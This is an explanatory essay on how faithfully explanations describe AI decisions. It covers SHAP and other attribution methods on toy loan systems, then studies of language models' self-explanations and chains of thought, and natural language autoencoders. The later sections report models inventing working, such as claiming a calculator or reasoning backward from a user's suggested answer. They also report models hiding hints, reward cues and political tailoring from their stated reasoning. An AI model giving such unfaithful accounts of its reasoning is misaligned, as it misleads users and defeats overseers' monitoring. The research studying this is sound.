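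Suppose the lender has had only two earlier applicants, one with an income of 60 and no missed payments, and one with an income of 40 and 2 missed payments. Their mean income is 50, their mean number of missed payments is 1, and their average score from System A is 45. Our applicant, with an income of 40 and 3 missed payments, scores 25. SHAP divides this difference of −20 among the inputs.

When a system adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight multiplied by its difference from the mean. Income has a weight of 1, so its share is 1 × (40 − 50) = −10. Missed payments have a weight of −5, so their share is −5 × (3 − 1) = −10. Adding these shares to the average score of 45 gives the applicant's score of 25.

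Most systems are not simple sums, so SHAP also has a general procedure that needs only a system's outputs. In a widely used version, the software creates test applicants by taking some values from our applicant and the rest from earlier applicants. System B's table stores no scores, so the calculation for B has to use its decisions, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

| Values taken from our applicant | Test applicants (income and missed payments) | Average decision |
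|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 0; 40 and 2 | 1 |
| Income | 40 and 0; 40 and 2 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 60 and 3; 40 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 40 and 3 | 0 |

If the software puts in her income first, the average stays at 1. If it puts in her missed payments first, adding her income then lowers the average from 0.5 to 0. SHAP takes the mean change over all possible orders, so income gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.25. Missed payments lower the average by 0.5 when they go in first and by 1 when they go in second, so they get −0.75.

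SHAP gives System A the same −0.25 and −0.75, because A makes the same decision as B about every applicant in the table. If B's builder had also stored A's scores, SHAP would give B the same −10 and −10 as A, although B never multiplies anything by 5. SHAP therefore can't show which computation took place.

Some researchers consider this an advantage. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, because otherwise the attributions would depend on "unimportant aspects of the models". A mechanist would reply that it matters whether a system weighs missed payments or looks up an answer.

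The explanation of System C can mislead even someone who cares only about behaviour. If neither earlier applicant lives in the refused postcode, C gets the same values as A, plus a 0 for our applicant's postcode. The 0 is correct as a comparison with those two people, but a reader could easily take it to mean that C ignores postcodes.

### The choice of comparison

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing an output among a model's inputs meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination of the other inputs. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after someone has decided how to calculate the output when some inputs are missing. That decision includes whom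 to compare the applicant with, and it can change the explanation a great deal.

| Comparison | Score in the comparison | Income's share | Missed payments' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income and no missed payments | 0 | +40 | −15 |
| Average earlier applicant | 45 | −10 | −10 |
| Income of 40 and 2 missed payments | 30 | 0 | −5 |

Each row adds up to 25, so all three are arithmetically correct. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an explanation of a refusal should use a comparison close to the standard for approval, as the last row does, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short.

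They also criticise how SHAP handles factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's estimated risk by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments separately add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter listing the two largest reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points. If the record of her credit use contained an error, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

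Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has a similar fault. If either of two problems triggers a penalty, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so the ranking would give neither problem any weight.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked how much a person can learn about a system from explanations like these. They represent what she already knows as a class of functions that the system might be computing. For example, she may know only that the system is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions such as "is the income below 45?" Learning her own result narrows the class to F_predict, the functions that would give her that result. The explanation usually narrows it further, to F_explain, the functions in F_predict that also fit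 the explanation.

An explanation can narrow the class of possible functions without being informative, because the functions it excludes may be almost identical to ones that remain. Günther and colleagues therefore consider a random sample of other applicants. They call an explanation informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which F_explain allows fewer combinations of outputs than F_predict. "The system refused you because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it excludes no functions that the output had not already excluded.

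Proven results exist for four kinds of explanation, including gradients and anchors. A gradient measures how steeply the output changes with each input at the exact values of the case being explained. An anchor is a rule that gives the right result for a stated share of the cases it covers.

| Explanation | Uninformative if she knows only that the system is | Informative if she also knows |
|---|---|---|
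| Gradient | A smooth function | Limits on its steepness and on how fast the steepness changes |
| SHAP values | A decision tree | A limit on the number of questions in a row |
| Anchor that is right 95% of the time | A decision tree | A limit on the number of questions in a row |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree | A limit on the number of questions in a row |

The proofs rely on how freely complicated functions can vary. A smooth function can have any gradient at the applicant's position and then bend sharply just beyond it. SHAP uses more of the system's behaviour, but apart from the overall average, it depends only on test applicants who share at least one exact value with her. If inputs are continuous, random applicants will almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to any sample of them without changing her SHAP values.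 Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom, because a tree with at most K questions in a row has at most 2^K endpoints, and a large sample can occupy all of them.

An anchor that is right 95% of the time does not show where its exceptions are. An anchor with no exceptions is informative about any tree, because it determines the result for everyone it covers. The nearest counterfactual is also informative, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same result as her. But the software people use to find counterfactuals usually can't guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

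Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided the rules don't overlap). Whoever controls a model can influence how harmless its explanations look, but the theorems also apply when a lender acts in good faith.

The explanations are still true, and "one fewer missed payment would have changed the result" is all our applicant needs to know if nothing else changes. But she can't infer from it how the system would treat someone slightly different. With 2 missed payments and an income of 39, she would score 29, and System A would refuse her again. The lender could also guarantee a range, such as "with your record, any income of 45 or more would have been enough", though someone with access to the system would have to check the guarantee.

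The theorems also assume continuous inputs, which System B's table of 2,000 possible applicants doesn't have. A counterfactual about B reveals the answer in one more row, and it counts as informative because a random sample has some chance of including that row. The theorems cover only what a person can rule out with certainty. Someone who thinks a very irregular tree is unlikely might still reasonably treat SHAP values as evidence. Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning, and any extension to text and language models, to later work.

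Günther and colleagues see their results as support for the conjecture that useful explanations of this kind are available for every input only if the system is already simple. That is close to Rudin's reason for using readable models. But "simple" has a very loose meaning in the theorems. SHAP is informative about decision trees with any fixed limit on depth, and a tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, far too many to read. Günther and colleagues also regard being informative as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

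### Explanations that ignore the model

An explanation that stays the same whatever the system does cannot be informative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods for explaining image classifiers gave nearly the same explanation whatever the classifier did.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the learned connection strengths in trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, randomizing the network should change the map substantially. This happened for maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, but maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when the whole network was random.

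In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so a network could learn them only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the network's answer.

These failures are hard to see. For a photograph of a bird, maps from another method, integrated gradients, still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions no longer resembled the original. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, produced very similar pictures. A map can therefore look convincing only because it outlines the object a person would point to.

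Guided backpropagation uses a network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. It works backwards through the network's units and discards negative values along the way. Its failure shows that an explanation computed from a network's internals may not depend on what those internals have learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A failure on one set of images therefore doesn't show that a method always ignores the model. Passing doesn't show that a map is right either, since a map can change when the network is randomised and still highlight the wrong thing.

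### Tests that choose different winners

Researchers have devised stricter tests of faithfulness, but these can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, each ranking a different pair of features highest.

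| Highest-ranked features | Error in predicting the effect of single removals | Score with only these features | Score without these features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The infidelity criterion favours the attribution that best predicts the effects of changes to the input, which ranks features 1 and 2 highest. Sufficiency favours features 2 and 3, which preserve the most of the score on their own. Comprehensiveness favours features 3 and 4, whose removal lowers the score most.

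Shanklin and colleagues argue that these criteria measure different things, rather than the same thing imperfectly. "These features mattered" can mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and in this example the two claims hold to different degrees for different features. Faithfulness is therefore "incompletely specified" until someone decides what an explanation claims.

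Readers learn little from a lender's report that its explanations passed a faithfulness test unless the lender also states which claim it tested. Otherwise, the lender could try several criteria and report only the one that makes its explanations look best.

Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight criteria, all of which judge an explanation by the model's outputs. So none could detect that "each missed payment was weighed at 5" is true of System A's computation and false of System B's. The researchers recognise that someone might instead require an explanation to match the internal computation, but they treat this as a different idea of accuracy rather than another way to specify the same one.

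### Can an explanation capture everything?

If an explanation reproduced all of a system's behaviour, there would be no need to choose which claim to test. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a theorem about when such an explanation can also be short. They conclude that a system cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

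Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

average of −log Q(y | x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y | x)

Here x is an input and y is an output drawn from the environment, such as a good answer to a question. Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that output, so the first term is small when the model performs well. C(y | x), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. It measures how complex the environment is. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can recover the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. Shortness is a proxy for interpretability, because people can't understand an extremely long explanation.

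The inequality makes sense if we treat the explanation as part of a description of the output y. Anyone who can recover the model's probabilities can use them to compress y into about −log Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and those bits are then enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program for y.

Suppose good answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and that 2,000 bits are enough to identify one when the model's probabilities are available. A completely faithful explanation must then contain about 8,000 bits on average, or roughly 1,100 characters at 7 bits each, which is only a long paragraph. An output never needs a program much longer than itself, so the theorem never requires an explanation of one response to be much longer than a response. It rules out almost no explanations of a loan decision, which is a single yes or no.

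For a complete explanation of a large model's behaviour on every input, a simpler calculation by Suzuki and Wang is more persuasive. A model's code and learned parameters describe its behaviour completely. A small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits of parameters. A person reading ordinary English around the clock would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters at that rate would take about 14 years. A shorter description may exist, but nobody has found one.

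The result depends on the environment being complex. If people's repayment followed System A's formula, the formula would be accurate, complete and short. Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general, so nobody can measure exactly how complex a real environment is to find the minimum length. Suzuki and Wang note that the inequality also covers a model's internal states if they count as part of its output.

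Some researchers infer from the theorem that AI governance should assume explanations will never be completely faithful. This is reasonable advice for large models, but it doesn't justify false explanations. The theorem does not apply to explanations that are almost complete, or to statements that are exactly true of part of a system's behaviour.

### From the model to the world

People often want an explanation of a model to help them understand the thing it predicts. A doctor may hope to learn signs of a disease, and a lender may hope to learn why people fail to repay loans. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to provide this understanding.

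In one study, networks learned to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on markers that indicate the left or right side of the image. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers were useful only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. To tell the markers apart from real signs of disease, people needed information that the maps didn't contain, namely where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

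More testing exposed that mistake, but it can't expose every mistake of this kind. Oh and Jin imagine a network that relies on how patients lie or stand for the X-ray, in a world where sick people take up a different position in every group that researchers can test. The network would pass every test. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the mistake, but no such patient would appear unless someone arranged it, and that person would need to know in advance that position and disease are separate.

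A model could be right about every possible patient and still reach its answers in a way that has nothing to do with how the disease works. Two such models could have the same outputs but different internal structures, as A and B do. Faithful explanations of the two models would disagree, but there would be equally good evidence that each explanation described the disease.

Better access to a model's internals does not solve this problem, because researchers learn more only about the model from a detailed account of its circuits. If they instead built known facts about a disease into the model from the start, a faithful explanation might describe the disease correctly, but only because the researchers had supplied those facts.

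Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, as long as people check them against existing theory, evidence from similar cases or new experiments. In Craver's terms, an explanation of a model can contribute to an account of how the world might work ("how-possibly") but can't establish how it does work ("how-actually"). A faithful explanation could show that a lender's system counts missed payments against applicants, but not whether missing payments makes people less likely to repay a new loan or whether both result from something else, such as losing a job. The lender would have to study borrowers to find that out.

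## Whether language models describe their own reasoning correctly

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much easier than calculating an explanation from its inputs and outputs. In the study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, Lindsey and colleagues compared one of the model's explanations of its own reasoning with what they found inside it.

Researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got this, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. When the researchers traced the model's internal computation, they found a different method. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends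 in 5.

Claude also used the table in text that had little to do with arithmetic. For example, it used the entry for numbers ending in 9 and 6 to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from the method it uses. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to learn to calculate internally without such guidance, so nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method. Barez and colleagues contrast modern models with older systems such as MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that could show users the rule it had applied.

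Claude's account correctly justifies the sum, since anyone who follows the steps can see that the answer is 95. But it is mostly false as a report of how Claude got the answer, which is what the researchers had asked for, although the part about 6 and 9 is close to something Claude did. A mechanist would reject the account. Someone who cares only about the pattern of behaviour would object less, because carrying gives the same result as Claude's method whenever Claude adds correctly. On the purpose view, the account is good enough for a pupil who wants to check the sum, but not for an engineer who wants to know why Claude got another sum wrong.

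### Genuine and invented working

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help produce the answer because the model uses what it has already written as input for what it writes next. Lindsey and colleagues examined whether a model had actually performed the steps it wrote in three chains of thought.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Claude answered 0.8, and the tracing showed that it had worked out the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Claude can't calculate directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of any calculation and concluded that Claude had probably guessed, though their method could have missed something.

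In the third case, the user asked for 5 times the same cosine and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine, which is actually about 0.755. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", Claude's answer moved away from 0.8. Claude's working fails even as a justification, because Claude derived the cosine from the answer that the cosine was supposed to support.

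The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's working always ended at the suggested number. In the square root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 was 8 and gave the correct final answer. This test exposes the invented working without access to the model's internals, so researchers can run it on many models.

### Planted hints

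Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the models then tended to choose the first option on new questions too, but generally gave other reasons for their choice.

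In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports, as their main result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

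Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, but the rate varied widely with the kind of hint.

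| Hint in favour of the wrong answer | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position, rarely changed a model's choice.) The rate also ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with a model's size.

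These rates depend on how researchers measure them. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. A second way of judging the same answers raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Rates are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies.

Whether people learn about a hint also depends on which text they see. In a rougher keyword check, Young found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero.

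Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer may not help much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain those answers, the models seldom mentioned the inserted text, especially if it was extreme.

Most of these hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic kind on 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One question concerned a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the hint revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The hint came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails, and it either summarised the user's views or only implied them.

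Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, rather than just mentioning those views. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the hint came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A lender's model that reads applicants' files through a tool might therefore state its reasons less often than tests with ordinary messages suggest.

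The researchers also instructed the models to say where their information came from and how it had shaped their answers. This narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring for seven models, but for four of them this was mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common when the hint was in the user's message.

The hint experiments count against self-explanations on all three views of correctness. If a professor's opinion changes a model's answer, that influence is part of both the model's input-output behaviour and its mechanism, and most people who ask for an explanation would want to know about it. So the experiments don't show that a correct explanation has to describe the mechanism. The researchers found these omissions by changing the text the models read, without examining the models' activations.

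Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) checked whether each of 30 chains of thought acknowledged an authority's opinion and measured how strongly that opinion acted inside the model. The two were almost uncorrelated, although such a small sample can't establish that they are unrelated.

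### Explanations that make a model more predictable

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property called simulatability.

In their experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a similar patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. A second model, the predictor, uses the first answer to predict how the original model will answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The original model then answers the question about the new patient, and the researchers check both predictions against that answer.

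They measure the benefit of the explanations with a formula:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If explanations raise its accuracy from 70% to 79%, its error rate falls from 30% to 21%, so the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, a gain of 0 means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

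Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, work, income, banking and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors and found that every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The gains varied by subject, from an average of 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. A perfect score is impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, but this doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For example, always predicting the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would give a gain of 77.8%, whereas using its explanations gave 35.6%.

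Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The share that did so ranged from 5.8% to about 15% depending on the model, and it was lower for the larger models than for the smallest ones.

GPT-5.2 gave one of these misleading explanations in a moral dilemma where a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. But when the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. The stated principle predicts the wrong choice in the second case, so even someone who cares only about behaviour should call the explanation false.

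The experiment mostly supports the view that explanations can be correct by capturing a pattern. All 18 models produced explanations that gave an observer true information about the models' behavior. But this measure can't show whether an explanation describes the computation. System A's formula would score a perfect 1 as an explanation of System B, because it predicts every answer in B's table.

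### How both results can be true

Low disclosure rates are compatible with positive simulatability gains because the two measure different things. Hint experiments test whether an explanation discloses one particular cause. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a change to the prompt if and only if the change affected the decision. Simulatability measures how much an explanation improves predictions of the model's behavior overall.

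Suppose a lender's language model has learned System C's rule but explains every decision using System A's formula. An observer who could predict 70% of its decisions without the explanations might predict 98% with them, and be wrong only about some applicants from the refused postcode. The gain would be 0.28 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.93. But the disclosure rate for postcode would be zero, because the explanations would never mention that an applicant's postcode had led to her refusal.

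Conversely, an explanation can disclose a cause but barely help anyone predict the next decision. For example, "I took your postcode into account" leaves out which postcodes count against people.

Hint experiments count only answers that seem to have followed the hint, and many of the hints are ones a model should have ignored. Mayne and colleagues instead used ordinary differences between real patients, employees and bank customers. They criticise hint experiments because better models should be misled by fewer hints, which would leave little to measure. That hasn't happened with hints about the user's views. Gema and colleagues found that, on questions where a model took no firm position without a hint, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the hint, depending on how it was delivered.

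This difference favours the purpose view. An applicant who wants to know how the lender would treat her if she had a better record needs an explanation that lets her predict its decisions. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether the explanation would disclose the use of a postcode, which can't be determined from a high average gain. Mayne and colleagues warn that their average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

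### Do models know themselves better than others do?

A model's explanation might help an observer only because any sensible explanation would. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, for example using GPT-5's explanation in place of Claude 4.5's. They compared how much each kind of explanation helped the observer for the top three models in each family.

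| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of a self-explanation's value could therefore come from general knowledge about which factors usually matter. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own choices using this kind of knowledge.

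The small remaining advantage could have more than one source. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models are good at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. According to the paper, models do have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but their success at predicting their own outputs doesn't show any awareness of how they process information. For example, Claude could be very good at predicting its answers to sums without knowing how it adds.

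*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another experiment, which comes closer to asking a lender's model how heavily it weighed missed payments. Researchers randomly chose weights for five attributes, such as the features of a product. They then trained two models on thousands of choices that fitted these weights, but never showed the models the weights.

The researchers then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights that drove the models' choices was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where 1 would be perfect. For models without this training, the correlations were close to zero. The trained models' reports therefore contained information that common sense could not have supplied, but they were far too imprecise to show an applicant that a missed payment counted for exactly 5.

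Even in these reports, the models may be recalling a fact about their preferences that they learned in training, rather than observing a decision. If so, their reports could become outdated when their behaviour changed. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It trained models to explain themselves using a fixed set of examples, and the models' behaviour drifted during the training. Their explanations ended up fitting their new behaviour better than the behaviour in the examples.

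Other results are less favourable. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models could estimate the setting that controls how random their outputs are, but no better than they could estimate it for other models. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models usually failed to predict what they would have decided given different information. It proposes letting a model put the altered question to a fresh copy of itself. Similarly, a lender could check whether one fewer missed payment would have changed the result by resubmitting the application with that change, instead of asking the model to guess.

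### Explanations that people can act on

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them.

This is partly because they distrust current tests of faithfulness. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a changed answer may not be due to the change researchers made. Even removing a comma can alter an answer. And if researchers delete the words an explanation cites, the model may fill the gap from its general knowledge. Models have continued to predict whether a text was positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed a feeling.

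Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to assess rather than as accounts of how the model reasoned. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. She can check the evidence against the patient's records, so she doesn't need to know whether that evidence influenced the model. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is useful in the same way.

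However, they don't want actionability to replace faithfulness, and write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". This seems too strong for the doctor, who can safely use a good argument wherever it came from. But it is right about an applicant who was refused a loan, because she can't check a statement about the lender's system. If a model wrongly tells her that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, she may wait years for her record to improve and still not get the loan.

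An explanation can also seem actionable because it is persuasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. They therefore propose comparing the decisions people make with and without explanations, including how often people wrongly override a correct answer. They have not yet run such experiments, so the case for actionability is still mostly an argument about what researchers should measure.

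Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using language models to put technical explanations into plain words. A lender could calculate SHAP values for a loan refusal and have a model turn them into a letter. The model would be describing numbers it was given rather than its own reasoning, and someone could compare the letter with those numbers. The model could still leave out a cause or invent one, so they recommend checking the text before anyone relies on it.

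## Whether text generated from a model's internal activations is more accurate

A language model's explanation of its own answer need not match the computation that produced the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic started from the computation instead, training language models to turn activations into English. If access to a model's internals were enough to make an explanation correct, these descriptions should be correct.

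### From numbers to words and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both initially copies of the model that researchers want to understand. The verbalizer receives one activation from that model in place of a word and generates a short description of the activation. The reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone.

Researchers then compare the rebuilt activation with the original. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and they reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small difference. This training doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what any activation means.

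The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means the descriptions were no better than guessing the mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of about 0.6 to 0.8.

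This score does not reward readable English. The two copies could develop a code that only they can decode, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore added an initial training stage. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many passages of text and asked it what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. This stage alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for writing too differently from how it wrote after the initial stage.

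These precautions seem to have worked. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the exact wording probably did not contain a hidden code. But the precautions also mean that the verbalizer learned to describe activations from guesses Claude made by reading the text, without looking inside any model.

### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions refer to anything that affects a model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned its rhyme.

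The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The researchers then added the difference between the two to Opus 4.6's own activation at the line break, a procedure called steering. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

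This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The successes may also have a less interesting explanation, since adding something related to mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse".

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description generated from its activations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit contained no odd numbers for the model to copy, so the activation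 probably carried information about the reward. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour on the public version of the model.

### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that a description in the rhyme experiment quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt.

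Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by having another model compare the descriptions with the text Opus 4.6 had been processing. About 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, but only 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that wasn't mentioned in the passage.

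More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to judge whether any single claim was true.

Anyone can check these claims against the text. The method is used for claims about what the model is planning or why it acts, which are much harder to check. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could make its own inference from the activation and report it as the original model's. Given an activation from a loan application with 3 missed payments, it might generate "about to refuse because of missed payments", regardless of what the lender's model was going to do.

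### Identifying a state without explaining it

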